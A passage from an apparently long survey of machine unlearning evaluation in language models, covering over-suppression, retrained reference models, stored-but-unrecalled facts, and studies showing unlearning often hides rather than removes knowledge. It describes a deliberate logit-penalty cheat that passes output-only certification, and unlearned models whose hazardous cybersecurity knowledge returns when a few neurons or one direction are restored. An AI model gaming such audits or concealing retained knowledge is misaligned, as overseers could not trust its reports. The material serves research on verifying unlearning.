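But anyone can find Zhu's birthplace by picking the city the suppressed model rates least likely. If the developer has suppressed 48 people's birthplaces this way, the same rule finds all 48, whereas with an ignorant model it would find about four by luck. Under Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information, an observer allowed to use this rule can extract all the information about each person's birthplace, which is ln 12, or 2.48 nats.

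The two models also respond differently to evidence. Suppose the tester rules out ten of the false cities, leaving only Shanghai and one false city, and each model rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The ignorant model now gives Shanghai a probability of one half. The suppressed model gives it about one in 91,000 and is almost certain of the false city. Correct information that should have removed the suppressed model's epistemic uncertainty has instead made it confident in a false answer.

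Over-suppression means giving the true answer a lower probability than a never-taught model would. In this example, the model gives Shanghai a log-probability of −13.8 nats, compared with −2.5 for a never-taught model, so it over-suppresses the answer by 11.3 nats. Other names for this include "over-unlearning", used in the benchmark *MUSE* (2024), and "over-forgetting", used in *FaLW* (2026). In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) trained models on invented people from twelve cities and found that every unlearned model gave the true city a far lower log-probability than never-taught models did.

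High entropy is therefore not evidence of ignorance, though some researchers have treated it as such. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) define unlearning as reaching about the same entropy as a model trained without the fact. The suppressed model above comes very close to meeting that definition. Their method trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about a person. When they then forced the model to answer yes-or-no questions about that person, its entropy was 0.65 nats out of a possible 0.69, and they concluded that it truly did not know the answers. Yet it said yes to 77.6% of the true statements and to only 58–66% of the false ones. There were just 23 true statements, so the difference could be chance, but a model can have near-maximal entropy and still favor true statements this much.

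The multiple-choice result is more persuasive. With five options, the model chose the right one 18.9% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. An over-suppressed model would score near zero, because it would avoid the right option.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, include this in their goal for models that handle both images and text. On forced-choice questions, the model should rank the true answer neither first nor last, since a consistent last place is "reversible anti-knowledge". It is unclear whether their method meets this goal. On the forget set, one of their models picked the right option only 1.67% of the time, far below chance for a question with a few options. Either the model was declining to choose, or it ranked the true answers near the bottom.

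### Measuring the distance from a retrained model

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran one of the most thorough comparisons with never-taught models. They used nine small open models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds for each model, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, they taught a model four made-up facts to forget later and four to keep. They then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten to produce the never-taught reference. Teaching both sets together matters because otherwise a method could succeed by restoring the model from before the training.

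From these 45 models, Yang and Yeung produced 820 unlearned ones, using five methods at various settings. A common test of such models compares their answers with those of the never-taught reference, using the wordings from training. Yang and Yeung checked this test against paraphrases kept out of both training and unlearning. The models that passed the common test had an average loss on the facts targeted for removal that was 2.82 nats below the never-taught level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16).

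Loss is the negative log-probability, so a lower loss means a more likely answer. When the wording changed, these models' loss on the forgotten answers was 2.82 nats lower than a never-taught model's, which means they gave those answers about 17 times the probability. Some of the knowledge therefore remained, which makes this a case of under-suppression, though Kaleem cites it as another case of over-suppression.

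In a separate comparison, Yang and Yeung also found over-suppression. Gradient ascent and NPO made the forgotten answers far less likely than they were in the reference model, even after 32 combinations of settings had been tried. The same methods could also suppress too little. Of the models produced by gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on particular wordings, 77–87% still showed leftover knowledge on paraphrases. Two methods that change the weights more directly made the model forget across wordings but damaged the facts it was meant to keep.

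The never-taught model's loss on a fact also varies between builds. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the model several times from the same data, and in the median model family, 90% of the differences in loss on individual facts were at most 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability. This 90th percentile ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 in the Qwen models. For a single fact in a Qwen model, a gap of 2.82 nats would therefore be within the variation between two equally ignorant models. The average gap across all the cases is much harder to explain that way.

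### Certifying ignorance without the reference

A developer who can't afford to train a never-taught model would want a test that works without one. Yang and Yeung tried a certificate that required a model to show no leftover knowledge on paraphrases, keep its loss on the retained facts below a fixed limit, and return to roughly its original state when taught the forgotten facts again. The never-taught reference model itself passed in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had never unlearned anything, failed the limit on retained facts in 41 cases, because the fixed limits were too strict for these models.

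They replaced the limits with ones based on the reference and on how much it varied between retrainings. Now 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed. But a noisier reference widens the tolerance, which makes it easier for a model to count as ignorant, and 29 of the 38 were Qwen models, whose references varied most. When they applied the tolerance of the family whose references varied least to every model, only four passed.

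The check for leftover knowledge was the part of the certificate that worked best. It compares the edited model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar facts that no model was ever taught, after subtracting the model's loss from before it learned anything. In a final test on models of known status, the check rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. However, it detects only answers that are too likely, and just 28% of the unlearned models that passed it were within retraining noise of the never-taught level.

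A deliberate cheat did better. Yang and Yeung left every fact in the original model and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers to be forgotten. Logits are the scores a language model gives tokens before it computes probabilities, and subtracting 10 divides the odds of each answer by about 22,000. In 12 of the 45 cases, the result passed all the tests that use only outputs, because the penalty happened to bring the answer close to its probability in a model never taught the fact.

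A developer could do better than this by adjusting the penalty. In the twelve-city example, if the original model gives Shanghai a probability of 0.9, subtracting about 4.6 from its logit lowers that to 1/12. If the other cities share the remainder evenly, the output is identical to an ignorant model's for that question. An ignorant model must match the never-taught model's probabilities, but a match on a finite list of questions can't prove ignorance. Yang and Yeung expect retraining to expose their cheat, since a model that uses it relearns the facts instantly.

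They also proved a limit on choosing between unlearned models without a reference. Suppose two situations look the same to the tester, but the remaining data imply Zhu's birthplace in only one of them. A never-taught model would name Shanghai in that situation and guess in the other. The tester has to choose the same unlearned model in both, and under the proof's assumptions no model is right for both. So choosing without a reference works only if the tester can determine from what is observable how likely a never-taught model would be to give the answer. This limit doesn't apply to someone who can inspect the weights or knows how the developer trained the model.

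### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Forecasting researchers can avoid training a never-taught model by asking an existing model about a past event and instructing it to use only what was known before some date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works with nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. Some questions were resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The others were resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen them.

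They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the instruction produced real ignorance, the models should have scored equally well on both sets. On average, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets.

After the instruction, ordinary models still scored 0.064 better on the questions whose outcomes they had seen, and models trained to reason at length before answering scored 0.086 better. Asking for written reasoning didn't narrow these gaps, which were then 0.067 and 0.097. Yet 98.8% of the written explanations from the models trained to reason didn't mention anything after the cutoff. The instruction worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics,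 where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events such as elections are harder to suppress.

The two sets contain different questions, so the later ones might just have been harder, but human forecasters scored about the same on both, 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. A second check used questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known. This is good evidence of leaked knowledge, but the comparison is rougher than Yang and Yeung's matched retraining because the two models differ in many other ways.

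Telling a model to be ignorant doesn't change its weights, so the knowledge remains and the model forecasts too well. Over-suppression makes forecasts too bad, so a method that left knowledge in place on some questions and over-suppressed it on others could match a never-taught model's average score without being ignorant of anything. The two models therefore have to be compared question by question.

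### Objections to the reference model

The obvious objection is that retraining is often prohibitively expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept this but reply that the expense of checking a goal doesn't change the goal. They suggest stand-ins, such as retraining a smaller model or, if the facts entered at a late stage of training, using the last version saved before that stage. *FaLW*, which deals with classifiers, estimates the target from the model's predictions on other examples of the same class that it wasn't trained on. For Zhu, a developer could ask the edited model about a few hundred invented people and see what probability it gives to cities like Shanghai. This test would cost little and would catch the crude over-suppression in the twelve-city example, but it would miss anything that a never-taught model could infer about Zhu in particular.

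The variation between retrainings is a more basic problem, because it means no single probability for Shanghai is right. The formal definition allows for this by comparing distributions, but estimating a distribution requires several retrained models. The model that undergoes unlearning varies too. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that results can depend on the seed used to train that model, so a result from one trained model may not hold for another.

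The order of training also matters. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the forget set, including gradient ascent and NPO. It proves for a simple linear model that two copies trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially during gradient ascent. Each step moves a copy in proportion to its own error on the forget set, so any initial difference in those errors grows by at least a constant factor with each step. Eventually, the two copies can't both be close to the same never-taught model.

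Yu and colleagues saw similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned four data sets, and the one to be forgotten came first, second, third or last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the forgotten responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. They conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed target for these methods. That seems right for a method that ignores the training history. It is a weaker objection to the standard itself, because a developer who knows the order can retrain in that order and get a definite reference. The result doesn't cover methods that use the retain set.

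Finally, a model that was never taught a fact may not be ignorant of it. In TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Yang and Yeung found that the official retrained model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the facts it was never taught, compared with about 8 on unrelated new questions. They attribute the low loss to answers that a model can infer from the style of the other biographies. Their check for leftover knowledge rejected every unlearned model on TOFU because it required a level of ignorance that not even the retrained model had. In a controlled experiment, they could detect facts that can be inferred this way by giving the untaught base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and measuring how well it predicted the answer. The resulting estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much the model had actually gained from the forgotten data.

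Skills can come back in the same way. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the player's move above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on checks. The withheld training still made a difference, since a related model that was given games with checks, but never trained on the replies, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. A tester who expected a never-taught model to fail could mistake this sort of inference for hidden memory.

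Yoon and colleagues think the standard still holds when the never-taught model answers correctly. In their view, if the remaining data contain or imply Zhu's birthplace, an unlearned model should still be able to give it, and preventing the model from doing so is a separate requirement. This position is consistent, and it suits a dispute about whether a company may use a particular document. It will not satisfy Zhu, who wanted the birthplace kept private and has no reason to care which document the model got it from.

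## Facts that ordinary models store but fail to recall

A model can sometimes infer a fact it never learned. An unedited model can also store a fact and still answer a question about it incorrectly. If this is common, a wrong answer after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

### How often recall fails

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a Google Research study, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models for facts that the models store but fail to recall. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

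The researchers test whether a model stores, or "encodes", this fact by showing it the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asking it to continue. A second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. The model answers each version eight times, without reasoning first, so that it has little chance to work out the name. It counts as encoding the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to either version are correct.

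Knowing the fact is a stricter condition. The model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time, without seeing the article. Two questions ask for the bassist, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed. Calderon and colleagues tested each model with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They then sorted every fact into one of five profiles.

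| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
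| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively, but fail to directly recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite storing them. With thinking, they still miss 11% and 12%. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, fails mostly because it lacks the facts.

These figures give a rough idea of how strongly a wrong answer suggests that a fact is missing. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered wrongly on about 35% of the facts it encoded and on nearly all of those it didn't. A wrong answer is therefore less than three times as likely when the fact is missing as when it is stored, so a tester who started with even odds should end up just under 75% confident that the fact is missing. A wrong answer from an edited model is even weaker evidence, because the developer trained the model to fail on that question.

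Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the study's definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Yet even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 answered correctly for only 82.9% of the facts it encoded. The study covers only Wikipedia facts that take a single step to retrieve, so the percentages may differ for other facts.

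Recall fails most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-read pages. Personal details about a private individual are usually obscure too, so a model could easily fail to recall them before anyone tries to remove them.

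Reverse questions are also harder, but only when the model has to produce the answer. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four options to choose from, they did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and often better. This suggests that the models had stored the link between band and bassist and could recognise it in both directions.

### Why reasoning helps

Recalling who played bass in a band doesn't obviously require reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. One was that thinking might make the answers more varied, so that a correct one occasionally turns up by luck. But greater variety can't explain why models trained to think became more consistently correct over their eight attempts.

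Thinking might help a model infer an answer from other facts, or it might help the model find an answer it already stores. When the models trained to think did so, they correctly answered 40–65% of the questions about encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but only 5–20% of those about facts they hadn't encoded. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps with recall. They acknowledge that some of this difference would also be expected if the models were inferring answers, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

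In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the model writes. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. This raised accuracy on a set of short factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length mattered. The additional passes through the model's layers can apparently help it find the answer, even though the text is meaningless. But the filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and past about 2,000 tokens, adding more lowered accuracy.

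The content of the reasoning helps by providing cues. When the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning turned off, it named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and put this list in the prompt, without the line that identified the tenth king. The model still answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. The list worked much like the category names that Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students, except that the model generated the cues itself.

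Such cues can also mislead. On the same set of short questions, reasoning that contained at least one false fact led to a correct answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% when all the facts were correct. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

Letting a model reason is a better test of what it stores than asking for a quick answer, but it can still miss stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. An edited model that fails to recall a fact after its usual reasoning might therefore succeed after such training.

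### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

A tester can also look at how a model ranks possible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge this way. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores above a plausible wrong one. They used only one wording of each question to save computation.

They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the true answer if it hadn't come up. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of them correctly, so K, the fraction ranked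 correctly, was 0.375. When the model was asked whether each answer was correct, and the answers were scored by the probability of a yes, K was 0.625. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

On average, K was 40% higher with the classifier than with the best method that used only outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck, because a question may have few distinct candidates. For the Volvo bus, a random ranking would put both correct answers on top one time in 15. But luck doesn't explain the difference in average K, which was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

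In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked only at output probabilities. They counted a question as a hit if the correct answer was among the model's k most likely tokens. For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer "Seattle" but also give a high probability to "Olympia", the correct answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's most likely token was correct 17.2% of the time. For the best-known subjects, the hit rate was 48.3% for the top five tokens and 90.5% for the top 100.

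Their prompt also told the models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model did so, Tao and colleagues discarded "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the next most likely one and let the model continue from there. This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the best-known subjects from 11.2% to 23.0%, but Mistral 7B's only from 16.5% to 16.7%. A model can thus answer "unsure" when it could have produced the correct answer, which is a reason to doubt an edited model's "I don't know".

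### Recalling a fact or guessing it

A model that had never learned any state capitals could still rank Olympia highly because it is a city in Washington state. A model that has no stored information about Zhu and gives 200 cities equal probability would place Shanghai in its top five 2.5% of the time, and in its top 100 half the time. A correct answer near the top is evidence of a stored fact only if it appears there more often than it would from guessing.

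Tao and colleagues don't measure how many hits guessing would produce. Their matching rule is also generous, because a token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. "Chang", the start of Changsha, would count as a hit for Shanghai. They argue that hits reflect real knowledge because the gap between hits and accuracy appears across subject areas, and because ranking the models by hits gives a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Good guessing could produce both patterns. The experiment with "unsure" is more convincing because it requires a correct final answer, but a model that has to guess will also get more answers right than one that declines to answer. Without a guessing baseline, their results show that models often have good candidates available, but not that they store the answers.

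Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguish three ways a model can complete a statement of fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may assume that someone with a Swedish-sounding name comes from Sweden. They call the first exact fact recall and the second heuristics recall. The third is guesswork, in which the model picks an answer of the right type but changes it when the prompt is reworded.

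To separate the three, they first classed an answer as guesswork unless it stayed among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. They then looked for cues that could explain a stable answer. For example, they asked the model which country the name is common in, and they replaced the name with "she" to see whether the model gave the same answer regardless of the person. They also used names from a fantasy name generator, which the model can't have learned any facts about. The older model GPT-2 XL still predicted, consistently across wordings, that Serok Nuvrome was a citizen of Ukraine.

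Earlier researchers had treated 1,209 facts as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these correct answers, or 42%, probably relied on such cues. Their filters detect whether a cue was available, not whether the model used it, and they miss some cues.

The two kinds of answer looked different inside the model. The researchers added noise to the name, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. For exact recall, the middle feed-forward layers at the end of the name mattered most, while for answers based on cues, several places mattered about equally. When the researchers averaged over a mix of cases, the result looked like exact recall, even though two-thirds of the examples were not.

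The other studies deal with guessing better than Tao and colleagues do, though neither rules it out. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions with many possible answers, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and left out professions and capitals as too easy to guess. To check that their classifier hadn't learned the answers from its own training data, they trained other classifiers on the text alone. These scored about 50% on a balanced test, or chance, while the classifier that used the model's activations scored 64%. This shows that the information came from the model, but the model could still have inferred a likely author from the language of a book's title.

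Calderon and colleagues selected facts that the preceding text shouldn't give away, and turned thinking off when they tested encoding. Gemma 3 1B could complete only 14% of the facts from the same text, so the answers can't be obvious to every model. But larger models are better at guessing, and the study didn't include a large model that had not been trained on the articles. The true encoding rate of GPT-5 could therefore be somewhat below 95%.

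Developers who want a model to unlearn a fact therefore need to check whether the model has stored it. If a model says that Lindgren was born in Sweden only because it is guessing from the name, there may be no stored birthplace to remove, and the model should give the same answer after a perfect edit. A tester who counts that answer as a failure would push the developer to suppress a reasonable guess.

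The right probability after removal also depends on the cues in the prompt. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the surname Zhu gives no clue to a person's birthplace because the researchers assigned birthplaces at random. For a real person, the surname might lead a model that was never taught the birthplace to put half of its probability on ten Chinese cities. If it split this evenly, Shanghai would get 0.05, ten times the 0.005 it gets when all 200 cities are equally likely. In that case, an edited model that gives Shanghai 0.05 may have no memory of Zhu, and one that gives it 0.005 is suppressing the answer too much. Testers who use invented people to estimate the right probability should therefore give them the surname Zhu, so that the model can make the same guess from it.

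## How removal methods lower a model's score

An unedited model can fail to recall a fact because the fact is obscure, whereas a model that has undergone unlearning fails because training changed its weights. Researchers can see how the weights changed by comparing them before and after unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison for public models trained to forget cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

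### Two ways to score the same question

The test was WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be useful in a cyberattack. Normally the model reads a question with four labelled answers and picks a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% this way, about what guessing would give, while their general performance stayed about the same, so the unlearning had worked by the usual criteria.

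Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. Suppose the question is where Zhu was born, and the options are Cairo, Lima, Oslo and Shanghai. A model might pick letters at random, yet give Shanghai a probability of 0.02 after "Zhu was born in" and each of the other three cities 0.001. It would rarely complete the sentence with "Shanghai", but Shanghai still ranks first of the four. To pick a letter, the model also has to match the right answer to its label and then output the label. An edit that disrupts those extra steps lowers the score whether or not it removed the fact.

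In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most questions the original model had answered correctly, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). Random ranking would put it first on 25% of them.

That baseline is probably a little low. People who write multiple-choice questions often phrase the correct option more carefully than the others, so a model with no stored knowledge could sometimes pick it out. Counting only questions the original model got right makes the baseline even less accurate, because easily guessed questions are more likely to be among them. A model that was never taught the facts would show how much guessing contributes, but developers rarely release one alongside a large open model. The experiments on the models' internals are therefore more informative than the count of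 14.

### Noise that the topic sets off

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes an activation from the text, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. If unlearning raises the activation, the neuron adds more of the same vector.

In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weakly active on other text. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, in this case the topic. The extra activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. It is absent on other topics, so the model keeps its general abilities. Nobody designed the trigger, and the low scores on cybersecurity come from disrupted processing rather than pretended ignorance.

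Noise can lower a model's score without deleting anything, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the part of the running total that carries the answer has length 10, and the overactive neurons add a vector of length 90 at a right angle to it. Models such as Llama rescale the total to a standard size before each layer uses it. Later layers would then receive the answer at about a ninth of its former strength, mixed with a lot of noise.

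*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, had already described representation misdirection (RMU) as flooding the running total with "junk" on hazardous topics. Removing the junk restored much of the lost knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap ran a comparable experiment on models made with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. On cybersecurity questions, these models' activations had shifted in one common direction. With that direction removed, the correct text ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

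The shift alone would prove little, because training a model on any narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The stronger evidence is that taking out one direction restored so many answers. Taking out the same direction for every question could not have supplied the answers to hundreds of different ones, so the remaining activations must have contained whatever the model needed to rank the answers correctly. Some of the restored answers may have come from good guesswork rather than stored facts, because noise would spoil guesses too.

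### Answers pushed down near the output

A different pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, which trains a model to resist being retaught the knowledge. In these models, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and then lose its lead shortly before the output. For Zhu, Shanghai would be the leading candidate halfway through the model but not at the end.

Unlearning raised the activity of the neurons responsible by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of several hundred under TAR. These neurons were already active on all kinds of text, not just text about cybersecurity, so the damage extends to other subjects. This may partly explain why gradient ascent wrecked the general abilities of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on facts about invented authors.

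With these four methods, the answer still forms inside the model and reliably looks weak only in the final output. Reading that output is therefore an especially poor way to check whether they removed the fact.

To test whether the altered neurons were causing the failures, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of them, out of about 460,000 neurons per model, to their state before unlearning in several of the unlearned models. Some of the correct answers that unlearning had pushed down then ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

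The restored neurons carry their original weights, but they probably didn't bring the knowledge back with them. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, 凤凰网 gives the range as 44 to 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons probably don't hold the answers to a long list of questions, though they could easily be blocking them.

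The comparison with random neurons shows that the effect depends on which neurons are restored. But it is less decisive than it looks, because if unlearning had barely altered most neurons, restoring a random few dozen would barely change the model.

### The nine other models

In the remaining nine models, the correct text did not rank first on most of the questions the original had answered. Some of these models may have lost the knowledge, but a low rank can't establish that, because several kinds of hiding would also produce one. Noise can scramble the order of the texts as well as the choice of letter. A method that trains the model to make certain text unlikely could push the correct answer to the bottom, as happened to Shanghai in the twelve-city example.

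The K-FADE and CUT results suggest that at least some of the nine models belong with the other fourteen. Before the intervention, the K-FADE and CUT models put the correct text first on fewer than half of the questions. Removing one direction brought most of the answers back. If the percentages refer to the same questions as the main count, these models were among the nine. Real removal is still a possible explanation for any model in which no such intervention works.

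The cut-off at half also limits what the count of fourteen models shows. A model that ranks the correct text first on 55% of the questions counts as retaining the knowledge, although it may have lost much of it. A model at 45% falls in the other group despite doing far better than chance. The figure of 14 out of 23 also doesn't estimate how often unlearning fails in general, because the sample consists of models that developers happened to publish, and all of them were meant to forget the same subject.

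The study covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. It also didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, which is much harder than ranking four prewritten answers. The results apply only to the models and methods tested and, as Inc. Russia notes, don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Networks small enough to inspect fully

In a model with billions of weights, researchers have to infer where a fact is stored. Two other studies used networks so small that the researchers knew the location in advance or could read it directly from the weights.

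Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a network to compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct them. Each of the 16 numbers gives the strength of one feature, and most features are absent from any given input. Because the network has only four internal numbers, the features have to share them. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. They then trained the network to stop reconstructing B but keep reconstructing the other features, without changing the encoder, the half that compresses the input.

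They measured how often an input with B got a higher B score than an input without it. A network that can't tell the difference gets 0.5. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505, so B seemed to be gone. Then they restored a single number, the constant that the network adds when computing its B score, and the average rose to 0.815.

The network sets negative scores to zero before outputting them. Training had lowered the constant so far that almost every score was negative, whether or not B was present. Before they were set to zero, the scores still differed between inputs with B and inputs without it. But with the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored networks detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

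Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that failed. They made the network report the size of the B score and ignore its sign. This raised its output for B, but most strongly when only A was present, and the measure fell to 0.159, far worse than chance. The same mistake is possible with a language model. If an intervention makes an edited model output "Shanghai" when asked about Zhu, the tester should check that it doesn't also output "Shanghai" for people born in Cairo.

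A fixed encoder is guaranteed to keep representing B, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an encoder that could change. When it learned as fast as the rest of the network, B's internal signal shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer helped. A linear classifier trained on the four internal numbers detected B barely better than chance, scoring 0.511. A more flexible classifier still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so B had not completely disappeared. The remaining signal was so faint that adding a small amount of noise lowered this score to 0.502.

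The cause of this fading was unexpected. B's signal shrank almost as far when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs and put no pressure on B's output at all. When they kept B out of the inputs during that training, its signal didn't shrink. B had been interfering with the reconstruction of the other features. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers proved that independent interference of this kind adds

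(σ²/n) · vᵀHv

to the error on the other features. Here v is B's contribution to the internal numbers, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to v. The cost grows with the square of B's contribution, so training on the other features wears B down wherever they can "feel" it, and leaves it alone where they can't.

Training on things the model should keep can therefore help erase what it should forget, at least when the two are unrelated. Facts in a language model are rarely unrelated. Zhu's birthplace shares weights with other facts about Shanghai, and those facts may benefit from the shared weights. Samanta and colleagues say their results don't establish that unlearning in language models works the same way. They do prove that useful information can remain just before the output even when the output reveals none of it, and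 that the outcome can depend on which weights are free to change.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks that learned logical formulas. A formula might be true if all the inputs in at least one of several groups of four are on, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15. Each group is called a clause, and the researchers can see from these networks' first-layer weights which neurons detect which clause.

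Three methods made the networks lose one clause and keep the others: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data that leaves the clause out.

After gradient ascent, the networks no longer recognised the clause, but the weights that encode clauses pointed in almost the same directions as before. The average cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for unrelated ones, was 0.000 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 for those that prevent false detections. Task vectors gave distances of 0.004 and 0.017. The distilled networks had distances of about 1, as expected for new networks.

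The edited networks then recovered the lost clause surprisingly easily when Kodama and colleagues trained them on only the other clauses, for up to 60 passes through the data. The researchers counted the clause as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time.

| Method | Distance of clause-detecting weights from the original | Runs in which training on other clauses brought the lost one back |
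|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% |

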